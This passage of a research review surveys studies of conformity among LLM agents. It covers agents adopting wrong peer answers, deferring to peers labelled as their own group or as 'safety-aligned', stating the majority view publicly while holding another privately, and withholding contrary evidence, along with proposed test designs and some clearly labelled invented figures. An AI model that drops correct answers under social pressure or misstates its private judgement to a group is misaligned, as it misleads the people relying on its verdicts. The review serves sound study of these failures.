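| Raw | None | None | – |
| Correct Guidance | None | Correct | – |
| Wrong Guidance | None | Wrong | 23.5% |
| Trust | Correct | Wrong | 31.3% |
| Doubt | Wrong | Correct | 47.2% |

The name *conformity rate*, which Weng and colleagues give the last column, is misleading under the Doubt protocol. The peers answer the final question correctly, so a model that switches from a correct answer to a wrong one has moved away from the group. The highest figure in the table therefore measures something closer to distrust.

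The other figures may also include changes caused by instability rather than by peers. If 10% of a model's correct answers would have become wrong anyway, a conformity rate of 23.5% would include many such changes. The formula also counts any wrong answer as conformity, even one that no peer gave.

The second measure, the *independence rate*, is the share of correct solo answers that stay correct under both Trust and Doubt. It was 19.6% for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2 and 57.6% for the 72-billion-parameter version. Longer histories lowered the rate, which for Llama 3 70B fell from 35.1% after one earlier round to 28.6% after five.

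Weng and colleagues tried two remedies:

- **A more independent persona.** New system prompts encouraged the model to think for itself. Independence rose from 28.6% to 40.0% for Llama 3 70B, and from 57.6% to 68.6% for Qwen2 72B.
- **Double-checking.** A follow-up message asked the model to check its answer. Llama's independence rose to 68.5%. For Qwen, however, losses under the Trust protocol rose from 30.5% to 45.0%, because it often dropped its own answer on reflection and joined the majority.

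A request to reconsider can therefore strengthen conformity as well as weaken it, depending on the model.

### Peers of the model's own kind

*LLMs Trust Their Own* (September 2026) tested whether a model's response depends on who its peers are. It used 12 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The nine tasks were the line test, four sets of knowledge questions and four sets of reasoning problems.

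Each model first answered a question alone. If it answered correctly, the researchers asked again in a fresh conversation that listed seven peers, all giving the same wrong letter and no reasons. They counted only switches to that letter as conformity. They also turned off the randomness in the models' answers, so repeating a prompt should give the same answer. This removes most random switches, although a model could still switch because the prompt was longer rather than because of the peers.

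When the peers had no labels, models conformed on 13.3% of questions on average. The six models that solved at least 70% of the questions alone conformed on 10.4%, well below the 32% Asch found in people. But the human and AI figures come from different tasks, and some small models exceeded 32% on the line test.

Models tended to conform most on the tasks that were hardest for the other eleven, with an average within-model rank correlation of 0.48. This fits informational influence, but lucky guesses may explain part of it. Suppose a model can solve 40% of the questions on a four-option test and guesses the rest. It will answer 55% correctly, and about 27% of those correct answers will be guesses. If it can solve 90%, guesses make up under 3% of its correct answers. So on harder tasks, the model will more often seem to give way on questions where its correct answer was only a guess.

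The researchers then added a sentence placing the model in a group and labelled each peer as belonging to the same group or another. In one version the groups were just "Blue" and "Green". The table shows how often models adopted the wrong answer, along with results the paper cites from a 1990 experiment on people.

| Groups | No labels | Peers from own group | Peers from other group |
|---|---|---|---|
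| Blue or Green | 13.3% | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| AI or human | 13.3% | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| Own model family or GPT | 13.3% | 16.4% | 6.9% |
| People (Abrams and colleagues, 1990) | 32% | 58% | 8% |

The last two columns give the cleanest comparison because only the peers' labels differ between them. Models followed their own group more in all three versions, and the difference measures deference. The difference was largest for the colours, which carry no information about who is likely to be right.

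Models gave outsiders less weight than they gave unlabelled peers, and gave insiders only slightly more. Neither the increase for peers from the same model family nor the decrease for humans was statistically significant. The researchers suggest that models may already assume unlabelled peers are human, which would explain why labelling them as human made little difference.

Hiding the peers' identities would remove these differences, but the models would still conform to unlabelled peers 13.3% of the time. Labels can also be false. Conformity rose to 19.6% when the researchers described the wrong majority as "safety-aligned" or "safety-audited" and left the model's own status unstated, although neither credential was relevant to answering the questions.

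Asch's participants became much more independent once one other person gave the correct answer, but the models didn't. With one correct peer among seven unlabelled peers, average conformity was 14.1%, about the same as before. The four largest models conformed slightly less, but five smaller models conformed more. When six AI peers were wrong and one human was right, models adopted the wrong answer 20.0% of the time, compared with 17.4% when all seven AI peers were wrong. A lone human in a group of AI agents may therefore have little influence, even when correct.

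Asking the models to reason before answering removed most of these identity effects. With reasoning, the average rates were 8.1% for peers from the model's own group and 5.6% for peers from the other group. Neither rate differed significantly from the 6.7% for unlabelled peers.

### The newest models

Rajasekaran and Vasileiou tested six current models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Each model filled the gap in each of ten sentences, such as "the ______ destruction of the rainforest", 100 times. It then chose between two candidate words and two fillers, 100 times alone and 100 times after one, two, five or ten peers had all picked the word it chose less often.

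With ten peers, the share choosing the peers' word rose by an average of 49 percentage points when the model sometimes wrote that word unprompted. The rise was 30 points for a word the model never wrote unprompted but that was close in meaning to its favourite, and zero for a word with a very different meaning. Going from five peers to ten made little difference.

Current models therefore still conform a great deal, but mainly when their own answer and the group's are both plausible. Conforming may be reasonable when two words fit equally well, but it matters for ethics because contested moral questions also have several plausible answers.

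*Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (2026) found something similar in accounting, where agents estimated a figure in an audit. A peer's challenge changed some estimates in 11 of 12 settings, all except Astra. It shifted the average estimate significantly in seven settings compared with a neutral control, while an unsupported challenge from a partner, who is senior to the agent, did so in nine. Being the challenger's equal gave agents only limited protection against an unsupported objection.

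### Who sees whom

In an Asch test, the agent sees everyone else's answer. In *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, Han, Tan and colleagues (2026) varied how many of the others' answers each agent saw, using groups of seven agents that judged whether 448 claims from the fact-checking site Snopes were true. Each agent saw the answers of two neighbours in a sparse ring, and of all six other agents in a complete network. Han and colleagues also tested layouts where a central agent's verdict became the group's, but the agents in those layouts didn't have equal standing.

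They also set how much each agent's own view counted. Let y be an agent's verdict, 1 for "false" and 0 for "true", and p its stated confidence. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, its new score is

s = [α × p × y + (1 − α) × Σ(pⱼ × yⱼ)] / [α × p + (1 − α) × Σpⱼ]

The sums run over the agent's neighbours, and a score of at least 0.5 becomes a verdict of "false". The weight α ranges from 0 (only the neighbours count) to 1 (only the agent's own view counts).

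Suppose an agent says "true", all its neighbours say "false", and everyone is equally confident. With α = 0.75, which Han and colleagues call "self-reliant", two neighbours produce a score of 0.4, so the agent keeps its verdict. Six neighbours produce a score of 0.67, so it switches to "false". Because the formula adds up the neighbours instead of averaging them, α would have to exceed 6/7 (about 0.86) for the agent to keep its verdict against all six.

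With GPT-4o and α = 0.75, the group's final accuracy was 79% in the sparse ring and 85% in the complete network, compared with 70% for the model alone. The complete network also reached unanimity faster, in 3.4 rounds instead of 5.1, but its agents made more errors with high confidence. A group that agrees quickly may be right more often, but its agents' confidence may be a less useful sign of when it is wrong.

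The weight on an agent's own view, α, doesn't fully control its independence. With α = 1, the formula gives the neighbours' views no weight, yet groups of GPT-4o agents in the complete network still became unanimous in 2.9 rounds on average. The agents read their neighbours' reports before stating each new verdict, so they could conform before the formula was applied. With α = 0, groups took 5.8 rounds, which contradicts the paper's suggestion that a lower weight on one's own view can speed up agreement.

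### A moral version of the test

Most of these tests use questions with known answers. Much of the design would also work for a moral dispute like those on "Am I the Asshole":

1. **Solo baseline.** Ask the model for its verdict many times, each in a new conversation. List every possible label, so that the model doesn't have to learn the options from its peers.
2. **Repeated asking.** Ask a second batch of times alone. The difference between batches shows how much the verdict varies by chance. Choose the peers' verdict from the first batch and measure the baseline on the second, because an answer that was unusually rare in one batch will tend to be more common in the next.
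3. **Unanimous peers without reasons.** Add scripted peers who all give a verdict that the model seldom chose. In a separate condition, have them all give its usual verdict, to check whether simply adding peers changes its answers.
4. **Unanimous peers with reasons.** Keep the same verdicts and add an argument for each. Also show the arguments with no mention of peers, which separates their content from the number of agents making them.
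5. **Varied identity.** Keep every word of the peers' answers and change only their labels, for instance from copies of the same model to another company's model or to humans.

Here are made-up results for a dispute in which all the peers blame the poster.

| Condition | Model blames the poster |
|---|---|
| Alone, second batch | 22% |
| Peers, no reasons | 40% |
| Peers with reasons | 55% |
| The same reasons, no peers | 45% |
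| Peers without reasons, labelled as its own kind | 46% |
| Peers without reasons, labelled as another kind | 34% |

The peers' verdicts alone add 18 percentage points, which is conformity without persuasion. The reasons add 23 points alone but only 15 when the verdicts are also present, so the two influences overlap. The 12-point gap between the labels measures deference. With 100 answers per condition, a gap of that size on one dispute could easily be due to chance, so researchers would need to average over many disputes.

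Hao and colleagues used a similar sequence on factual questions. Wang and Koch came closest to using it on moral dilemmas. They compared seven models' ratings before and after each model read arguments from three copies of itself.

The five more capable models conformed in 41.5% of trials on average when all three copies disagreed with them, and the two less capable models in 91.5%. Wang and Koch counted a trial as conformity if the model afterwards gave its original rating a probability below one half. That measure doesn't require the model to move towards its peers, and it could include dilemmas on which the model was already unsure.

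A single ally helped more in Wang and Koch's group experiment than in *LLMs Trust Their Own*. With one copy agreeing and two disagreeing, GPT-4o raised the probability of its original rating by 0.27, compared with 0.13 when all three agreed. But the copies always gave arguments, so we can't tell conformity from persuasion. Wang and Koch varied who held a position only in a separate experiment that had no group.

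Their results also suggest that factual tests may be a poor guide to moral ones. On moral dilemmas, most models moved readily towards a view one or two points from their own on a seven-point scale, but much less towards a distant one. This pattern mostly disappeared on factual questions, although the comparison used only 17 of them.

*When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure* (2025) tested bare verdicts on questions without a correct answer, such as whether agents valued promoting green energy. After each agent answered, the prompt reminded it of its answer and stated what percentage of its peers had answered the opposite. The reminder makes the test more like a real discussion, but the results then reflect both an agent's tendency to keep its earlier answer and its tendency to conform. De Marzo and colleagues left out such a reminder, so their lists of opinions test step 3 more cleanly,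 although their prompt didn't name both options. None of these studies combined all five steps on the same dilemmas.

### Scoring without an answer key

Even the full design would show only how often a model gave way, not how often it was wrong to do so. BenchForm's conformity rate counts correct answers that became wrong under Wrong Guidance, and wrong answers that became correct under Correct Guidance. Qwen2 7B scored 95.3% under Wrong Guidance and 98.7% under Correct Guidance. The model was doing much the same thing in both cases, following its peers, and the harmful changes can be told from the helpful ones only by using the answer key.

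An answer key also lets researchers compare the effect of peers with the number of answers they could have changed. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) measured how often an agent endorsed false answers on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The rate was 14.2% without peers, 9.0% after correct peers and 32.6% after wrong ones. Wrong peers raised the rate by more than correct peers lowered it, but they also had more answers to change. Correct peers reduced false endorsements by about 37%, while wrong peers reduced correct answers by about 21%. Researchers could not calculate either percentage for a moral dispute, because it has no answer key.

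Researchers could use disputes that nearly everyone judges the same way and count how often scripted peers persuade a model to abandon the common verdict. This would catch serious failures, but it would assume that popular opinion is correct and reveal little about contested cases, where the model may change its verdict more readily.

Researchers can also look for influences that are unjustified whichever verdict is correct. If a model accepts a verdict from Group Blue but rejects the same verdict from Group Green, the label has affected its moral judgement without giving it a reason to change. Treating model families differently is harder to criticise, because another family may make different mistakes and so offer more independent evidence. By that reasoning, a model should give more weight to agreement from outside its family, but the models in *LLMs Trust Their Own* gave it less.

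## Telling a changed mind from a changed answer

An agent that adopts its peers' verdict may have changed its view, or it may be giving an answer it would drop if no other agent could see the reply. The transcript can look the same in both cases, so researchers ask the agent again under different conditions, question it in private, or examine the model's internal state as it answers.

### Removing the changes that would have happened anyway

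Hao and colleagues used their three conditions (alone, with peers' answers, and with peers' answers and reasons) to sort cases by where the answer first changed. Each of the 5,200 cases in the table is one GPT-4o agent answering one factual question.

| What the agent did | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Changed its answer when asked alone | 1,923 | 37.0% |
| Kept it alone, but switched to a peer's answer on seeing the answers | 960 | 18.5% |
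| Kept it in both conditions, but switched to a peer's answer on also seeing reasons | 487 | 9.4% |
| Changed in some other way | 143 | 2.8% |
| Never changed | 1,687 | 32.4% |

The first row measures instability and the second conformity. The third comes closest to measuring persuasion, though Hao and colleagues call it only "reasoning-only peer adoption". To calculate the conformity rate, they divide the 960 cases by the 3,277 in which the agent kept its answer when asked alone, which gives 29.3%. They leave out the other 1,923 because when an agent changes its answer without any peers, it's impossible to tell whether peers would have changed it.

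To apply the same calculation to a moral dispute, suppose 400 agents give a verdict and then answer again in each condition. Asked alone, 80 change their verdict, leaving 320. Of those, 64 switch to a peer's verdict when they see the verdicts without reasons, so the conformity rate is 64/320, or 20%. Another 6 switch to a verdict that no peer gave. Of the remaining 250, 25 (10%) switch to a peer's verdict once they read the reasons.

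This method's weak point is that each agent answers only once in each condition. In the real data, 581 of the 1,923 agents that changed their answer when alone kept it when they saw their peers' answers. Some may have had peers who agreed with them, but others probably gave a different answer by chance. Chance can also make an agent keep its answer when alone and change it when it sees its peers' answers, which the method counts as conformity. Showing the peers' answers raised the number of changes by only 513, from 1,923 to 2,436. That is a net figure, since peers can prevent changes as well as cause them, but it is little more than half of 960.

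A second solo condition would help correct the conformity rate. In the invented example, suppose the researchers ask the 320 stable agents alone once more, and 24 switch to a verdict that a peer gave. The peers can't have caused those switches, so about 24 of the 64 apparent conformers would probably have switched anyway. Subtracting them gives a corrected conformity rate of 40/320, or 12.5%.

The solo question also needs careful wording. In a separate test on difficult science questions, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when told to answer again and 16.7% when told to reconsider. Models differed even more on the main benchmark, where DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed its answer in 12% of cases when asked alone and Qwen3-Plus did so in 74%. Researchers therefore have to measure instability separately for each model.

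An agent that switches only after reading reasons hasn't necessarily been persuaded by them either. Hao and colleagues showed agents a single peer with a wrong answer, using cases in which GPT-4o had seemed easy to mislead. GPT-4o adopted the answer 65% of the time when the peer only asserted that it was correct, 78% when the peer added text that sounded like reasoning but did nothing to solve the problem, and 87% when it gave a plausible but wrong argument about the question itself. GPT-4o was evidently responding partly to the length or appearance of an explanation. DeepSeek-V4-Flash adopted the answer 24% of the time after the bare assertion, 12% after the empty text and 37% after the specific argument. Its changes fit persuasion better, although the specific arguments were also longer.

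### Asking in private

A researcher can also ask for an agent's view privately, before and after the discussion. Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney (2024) did this in *Conformity, Confabulation, and Impersonation* with GPT-3.5 Turbo, now a very old model. They gave agents different national identities and had groups of five discuss questions with no correct answers, taken from international opinion polls.

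Some agents adopted another opinion during the discussion and then returned to their original one in private. Baltaji and colleagues interpret this as conformity without a real change of opinion. But the agents were also unstable in other ways. After debates, 15.6% of the private answers matched neither the agent's own first answer nor anything any agent had said. In 3.1% of debate messages, an agent claimed a nationality other than the one it had been given. These figures fell to 8.9% and 0.3% when the researchers asked agents to collaborate instead of telling them to debate and stand up for their opinions.

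Since some agents drifted to opinions nobody had voiced, others could just as easily have drifted to ones somebody had, which would look like persuasion. Baltaji and colleagues had no control group of agents that answered twice without a discussion in between, so they couldn't estimate how often this happened.

More recent work has found that agents' private answers changed more than their public ones. In *Believed but Not Said*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026) had ten agents discuss factual questions while some of them kept repeating a false answer. With three such agents present, the others gave the false answer in private after 51.6% of their turns but endorsed it openly in only 19.7%. In public, they mostly hedged or talked about something else. A reader of the transcript would have underestimated how many agents had changed their private answers.

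A private answer might only report what the group seems to have decided. To check this, Huang and colleagues returned to the saved discussions and asked the same agents separately for their own answer and for the group's conclusion. The agents kept 86% of the false answers when asked for their own. In 14% of cases, an agent gave the true answer as its own but said the group had settled on the false one, so agents could often tell the two questions apart. The wording still mattered for some models. Gemma 4's rate of false answers fell from 70% to 55% when the question explicitly asked for its own answer.

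The timing of the private question matters just as much. In *Phantom Consensus*, Sheshanarayana, Pal and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 480 workplace and policy cases, including hiring, content moderation and patient privacy. Four copies of a model each decided privately whether to proceed, block the action or send it for review. They then read comments hinting at what the group preferred, and each made a public decision. The researchers scored the decisions against answers they had based on official guidance. Gemini 3.5 Flash's accuracy fell from 78% to 61%, and the much smaller Qwen2.5 7B's fell from 77% to 29%. With neutral comments, Gemini's accuracy was 75%, so extra text alone explains little of its fall.

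Sheshanarayana and colleagues call the result a "phantom consensus", an apparent agreement that the agents' private judgements don't support. But the researchers collected those judgements only before the comments, so the agents may have changed their minds as well as their answers. When the researchers revealed the other agents' earlier private decisions, Gemini returned to the correct answer in 95% of the cases where it had abandoned it. This doesn't show whether Gemini had changed its mind or only its answer, because most of the revealed decisions were correct, and an agent that followed whichever majority it saw last would also have recovered.

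*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* assigned agents their private views in the prompt. Sixteen of the 20 agents in each group were told to oppose a social norm privately and given the goal of fitting in. Depending on the model, 64% to 94% of these agents did not oppose the norm in public, counting neutral statements as not opposing it. Without the goal of fitting in and the hints that everyone else agreed, the range was still 52% to 92%. These results show a real gap between private and public statements, but only for models playing characters with assigned opinions. An agent that reached its own verdict on a dispute might be either more or less likely to defend it.

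### What withheld dissent costs a group

Agents that keep their disagreement private could deprive a group of objections it needs. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this with simulated hiring panels in *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*. Five agents chose between two candidates, and the better one was the one with more positive findings. A shared briefing favoured the weaker candidate, while the evidence for the stronger one was scattered among the agents' private notes. In each of three rounds, every agent made a public recommendation and could reveal one note. The researchers asked for each agent's private recommendation in a separate message.

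Mansuri and colleagues count an agent as withholding dissent when its last private answer differed from the public majority but it then backs the majority in public. The name is somewhat misleading, because the count includes agents that changed their minds in the meantime. A second measure, *internalisation*, is the share of these cases in which the agent's new private answer had also moved to the majority. Only in the remaining cases did the agent say one thing in public and another in private. In models that reason before answering, the private answer had usually moved too. Clear splits between public and private answers appeared mainly in GPT-4o mini and when the instructions told agents to value cohesion.

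Mansuri and colleagues built a mathematical model of when a few correct agents can turn a mistaken group around. It uses three rates:

- c is how often an agent that disagrees with the majority backs it in public anyway.
- a is how often such an agent also adopts the majority's answer in private.
- γ is how much more often visible disagreement moves agents towards the correct answer than away from it.

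When nearly everyone is wrong, the number of correct agents is multiplied in each round by

1 + (1 − c)γ − ca

The middle term is the gain from dissent that agents voice, and the last is the loss from agents that give way and then accept the majority's answer. The correct minority grows if the gain is larger, which means that c must be below

c* = γ/(γ + a)

With made-up values of γ = 0.2 and a = 0.6, the critical withholding rate c* is 0.25. If agents withhold dissent 10% of the time, the correct minority grows by 12% a round. If they withhold it half the time, the minority shrinks by 20% a round. If a were zero, c* would be 1, so the minority could grow at any withholding rate below 100%. In this model, dissenters who change their public answers slow the group's recovery, but they prevent it only if they also change their minds.

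In the hiring task, the benefit of discussion over a simple vote shrank as withholding rose above the critical rate. Agents withheld less when told that an honest lone dissent was valuable, and more when told to value agreement. The pattern also appeared on two of three other benchmarks but was unclear on the third.

To test whether withholding caused the loss, the researchers changed some agents' public answers. When they made every agent publicly back the majority, the benefit of discussion nearly disappeared. When they replaced each agent's public answer with its private one, the benefit grew only for GPT-4o mini. The other three models tested this way, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, already gave nearly the same answers in public and in private, so withheld dissent wasn't the main thing limiting how much they gained from discussion.

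Groups gained more from discussion when reasoning was turned off or set as low as possible, in all six models that Mansuri and colleagues tested both ways. They attribute this mainly to internalisation, since agents that reasoned were more likely to accept the majority's answer in private as well. Reasoning models also tended to reveal notes that supported their current choice and withhold contrary evidence. A group can therefore lose useful objections even when every agent states its own view sincerely.

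### Looking for the original premise inside the model

A private answer is still something the model writes in response to a prompt. Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, looked for evidence in the model's internal processing instead. They used factual questions that take two steps to answer, such as "What is the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands?" The model has to get from the church to Spain and then to Madrid, so Spain is an unstated premise of the answer.

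An agent first answered alone, then answered again after three scripted peers all gave the same wrong answer, such as "Rome". Ni and Zou examined the model as it began its second answer, to see whether "Spain" was still present in an agent about to say "Rome".

A language model processes text in a series of layers, each passing a long list of numbers to the next. A *lens* is a calculation that turns the numbers at one layer into a ranking of the word pieces the model could produce. The older *logit lens* treats the numbers at a middle layer as if they came from the last. The *Jacobian lens*, on which Ni and Zou mainly relied, first adjusts for how later layers usually transform the numbers.

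They recorded a hit when the original premise ranked in the top 100 of at least 128,000 word pieces. They then subtracted the hit rate for an unrelated place and averaged the result over layers chosen in advance. A score of 0 means the premise was no easier to find than the unrelated place. In the table, "visible" means the agent could see its first answer when it answered again, and "hidden" means it couldn't. The scores cover only agents that gave in.

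| Model | Gave in, visible | Gave in, hidden | Premise score, visible | Premise score, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 8% | 89% | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 39% | 73% | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 25% | 36% | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 71% | 0.03 | 0.25 |

With the first answer hidden, all four models still represented the original premise while stating the majority's answer, so they can't have been reading it back from what they had said earlier. Qwen3.5 4B also gave in far more often when its first answer was hidden, which suggests that seeing that answer had helped it resist the majority.

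The agents that gave in also represented the premise behind their peers' answer, such as Italy when the peers answered Rome. Simply mentioning the wrong answer might have caused this, so Ni and Zou compared it with a *mention baseline*, in which the peers all gave the correct answer but one said it had briefly considered the wrong one. With the first answer visible, the peers' premise scored 0.40, 0.16 and 0.21 in the two Qwen models and Gemma, compared with 0.03 or less in the baseline. Llama showed almost no difference. On many of the questions, the peers' answer fitted several possible premises, so Ni and Zou don't claim that the agents identified the right one.

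Ni and Zou also tried to change the answers by strengthening the original premise inside the model. In Qwen3.5 4B, this made the original answer the most likely one in 41% of cases, compared with 8% when they strengthened an unrelated place. In Qwen3.6 27B, the figures were 19% and 9%, a difference that could be due to chance. The intervention had no effect in Gemma or Llama. They tried several strengths and reported the one that worked best, which makes the positive results look somewhat better than they are.

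A model can represent a premise without believing it. The premise also appeared in agents that had never given an earlier answer, so processing the question can be enough to produce it. Similarly, a person who had become convinced that the Sagrada Familia was in Rome might still think of Spain on hearing its name. To count as a belief, the premise would have to do more, such as guide the model's answers to other questions about the church. The intervention gives some evidence that the smaller Qwen model could still use the premise, but no evidence that Gemma or Llama could.

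A low score is even harder to interpret. When a coordinator ordered agents to state a particular answer whatever they believed, the premise almost disappeared in three of the four models. An order gives an agent no reason to change its mind, so the models probably hadn't worked out an answer, since they didn't need one. Llama's score of 0.03 therefore doesn't show that its agents had been persuaded.

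### Which methods work for moral verdicts

Of these methods, the repeated questions used by Hao and colleagues are the easiest to apply to ethical judgements, because they don't require an answer key. A researcher only needs to know whether a verdict changed and whether it matches a peer's. Keshmirian and colleagues already collect a private rating after each discussion of a sacrificial dilemma. They could add one condition in which the agent reconsiders its first rating alone, and another in which it sees its partners' ratings but not their arguments.

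Private answers also transfer well, and are especially useful where the instructions discourage an honest explanation. In the Reddit debates, Sachdeva and van Nuenen told agents not to switch to an incorrect verdict "just for the sake of consensus". An agent that did so anyway would be unlikely to admit it in front of the others. It might be no more honest in private, but it would be informative if it went back to its first verdict. The private question should ask for the agent's own view, and some agents should answer it twice with no discussion in between.

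The transcript has to stay in the prompt, because a model normally carries nothing over from one conversation to the next. In a new conversation without the transcript, it will tend to give its usual verdict, however convincing the discussion was. An agent's change of mind therefore normally lasts only while the transcript is in its prompt, whereas a person's can outlast the discussion.

The lens is the hardest method to apply. It needs an unstated premise that fits in a word or two and that the answer depends on. The verdict that nobody was at fault in the Disneyland dispute might rest on the girlfriend's honesty, the man's savings and the length of the relationship, but all of these are in the post, so finding "savings" inside the model would show only that it had read the post. Some moral cases depend on a single unstated fact, such as whether a remark amounted to a promise. Even then,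 finding "promise" wouldn't show whether the model treated the remark as one, or how much that mattered to its answer.

Reading the verdict itself with a lens may not work either. Ni and Zou first tried this on multiple-choice questions where a coordinator had told the agent to report a letter other than its own. The lens never ranked the agent's own letter first in 1,000 cases. Forum labels such as NTA are also short codes for an answer, so a lens could easily miss them too.

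A more practical test would be to ask about something that follows from the verdict. After Gemini changed its verdict to "nobody is at fault", a researcher could have asked it privately whether the girlfriend owed her boyfriend an apology. If it said she did, its label would have changed more than its judgement. If it said she didn't, and judged similar disputes the same way, that would be better evidence of a changed mind than any explanation it gave to the group. The researcher would also need to put the same questions to an agent that had read no discussion, since a model's answers to related questions aren't always consistent.

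Mansuri and colleagues' critical rate doesn't transfer to ethical judgements, because γ depends on knowing which answer is correct. But developers could count how often agents withhold dissent, and tally the private answers as a second vote. If four out of five agents clear the poster publicly but only two do so privately, a developer who reports the public vote is presenting a verdict that most of the group rejects when asked alone.

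## Comparing AI groups with human groups and expert panels

An AI group's votes, public or private, don't show how people would have judged the same case. To find out, researchers have to decide which people to ask and whether those people should discuss the case with one another first.

### Four human standards

*Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics* (Mugu, Carr and colleagues, 2025) describes a 79-year-old man, David, whose wife calls an ambulance because he has chest pain. He has had a heart attack before. He is distressed but knows who he is, where he is and what day it is, and he refuses any treatment. The crew must decide whether to take him to hospital.

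Suppose a group of AI agents answers yes. The table compares that verdict with four human standards, using made-up results.

| Standard | Result | Does the AI verdict match? |
|---|---|---|
| Individual opinions, averaged | 62% of people answering alone say yes | Yes |
| Near-unanimous annotators | 62% is too far from unanimous, so the case drops out | No comparison |
| Groups after discussion | 14 of 20 groups say no, usually after a member argues that a competent adult may refuse treatment | No |
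| Expert panel | Four of five physicians say no | No |

A developer could truthfully report either that the agents agreed with the public or that they disagreed with both experts and people who had thought the question over. The Moral Machine data belong in the first row and the clear-cut Scruples disputes in the second.

The last two rows can overlap, because experts may vote separately or deliberate. The physicians in the study by Mugu and colleagues answered without discussion, so their "consensus" was a majority of five separate answers.

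### A fair comparison has four cells

To find out whether discussion affects AI agents as it affects people, researchers need to have both groups judge the same cases, alone and after discussion. The invented figures below show how often each group would overrule the patient in cases like David's.

| | Alone | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 25% |
| AI agents | 35% | 22% |

Discussion moved people and agents in the same direction by about the same amount. The agents were 5 percentage points below people before discussion, and the gap afterwards was only 3 points. If the agents' figure after discussion is instead compared with the figure for people before discussion, the gap is 18 points, and the agents wrongly seem to have moved away from human opinion. Todorov and colleagues had no figure for people after discussion when they compared debating agents with Moral Machine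 visitors who had answered alone.

Without the solo answers, readers could also mistake the 25% and 22% for evidence that discussion works alike in both groups. The same figures could appear if discussion had changed nothing in either group.

Human and AI groups also need the same question wording, answer options, group size and stopping rule. Researchers should compare each group's joint verdict with a count of solo votes, because counting votes can make a preference look stronger even without discussion. Some people and some agents should answer twice with no discussion in between, to measure how much answers change without it. Because people remember their first answer, a separate sample of people for the solo condition would help.

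A limited search found no study of moral questions that tested both people and AI agents, each alone and after discussion. Two studies by Keshmirian together come close, since one tested people and the other tested agents. But the people had to reach agreement in groups of four or five, while the agents worked in groups of two or three and could give different final ratings.

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) comes closer to a fair comparison, though its tasks have correct answers. It put 96 people into 24 groups of four and gave them tasks that groups of models had also done. Each person made a decision, chatted with the group for 15 minutes, and decided again. The rules still differed for people and models. The prompt limited each model's message to one or two sentences, and people earned an extra dollar if their whole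 group chose correctly, which gave them a reason to persuade the others.

### Do agents change their opinions as people do?

*DEBATE* (Chuang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of this kind, with 2,788 people in 697 groups of four. Each group discussed one of 107 statements on which Americans disagree. Some statements were moral, such as "Euthanasia can be justified", and others concerned politics, religion or health.

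1. Each person privately rated the statement from 1 (certainly disagree) to 6 (certainly agree) and gave a reason.
2. In each of three rounds, everyone wrote a short public post and then chatted for four minutes with one other member, changing partners each time.
3. Everyone privately rated the statement again.

The researchers then created an AI stand-in for each participant, giving it that person's demographic details, first rating, reason and first post. The four stand-ins continued the discussion by themselves.

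To measure convergence, Chuang and colleagues calculated how much the standard deviation of the group's opinions changed. If four people start at 1, 2, 5 and 6, and the person at 6 moves to 5, the standard deviation falls by about 0.28. The table shows the average change for Llama 3.1 8B, the model they examined most closely, before and after they trained it on discussions from other human groups.

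| | Public posts | Private ratings |
|---|---|---|
| People | −0.08 | −0.10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.18 | −0.34 |
| Llama 3.1 8B after training | −0.11 | −0.06 |

In private, groups of the untrained Llama model converged more than three times as much as the human groups. The public difference is less certain, because the published margins (±0.17 for people and ±0.14 for Llama) are larger than the difference itself. The public measure also covers only the change from the first post to the third, which participants wrote before their last chat.

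The model's stand-ins responded more strongly to their partner's view than people did, and they tended to move away from the ends of the scale, while people more often stayed there. One participant began by certainly disagreeing that mainstream news organisations do a good job, and still called them "very biased" in the last round. The untrained stand-in's output described a change of view, and it ended at 6. The partners gave reasons, so this could be persuasion as well as conformity. Some of the convergence may also come from the design of the prompt, since it depended partly on whether the prompt kept an explicit record of the agent's stance.

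The study's design may also partly explain why people resisted convergence. The participants were anonymous strangers who met for half an hour and had no joint decision to make. A committee that has to approve or reject a treatment might converge much more. Every participant also took part in a discussion, so we don't know how far their ratings would have moved if they had simply been asked again.

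Chuang and colleagues found the same pattern in two other small models, Qwen3.5 4B and Mistral 7B, and report that untrained agents generally converge too much. But all these agents were imitating particular people. An agent giving its own verdict might be less likely to change it, as GPT-4.1 was in the synchronous Reddit debates. The training result suggests that developers who want agents to resemble a human group can reduce the excessive convergence.

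### Ethics committees, review boards and juries

The same limited search found no study that gave the same moral cases to both a group of AI agents that discussed them and a sitting clinical ethics committee, research ethics board or jury. The search covered juries only lightly and did not cover content-moderation panels, so comparisons with those groups may exist. The closest studies lack either discussion among the AI agents or a human panel.

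Mugu and colleagues compared three models with five physicians, who specialised in emergency medicine, surgery or radiology, on 44 yes-or-no cases about patients' autonomy. They measured agreement with *kappa*, which corrects for matches that would happen by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.77 among the physicians and 0.73 among the models. Agreement between the models and the physicians' majority was far lower.

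| Model | Matches with the majority, out of 44 | Kappa | Matches after prompt changes | Kappa after prompt changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27 | 0.32 | 39 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26 | 0.14 | 40 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 22 | 0 | 38 | 0.73 |

The models agreed with one another about as much as the physicians did, but often on different answers. A vote among the models would probably have matched the physicians little better than a single model did, so a developer would have been badly wrong to take the models' near-unanimity as a sign of expert approval.

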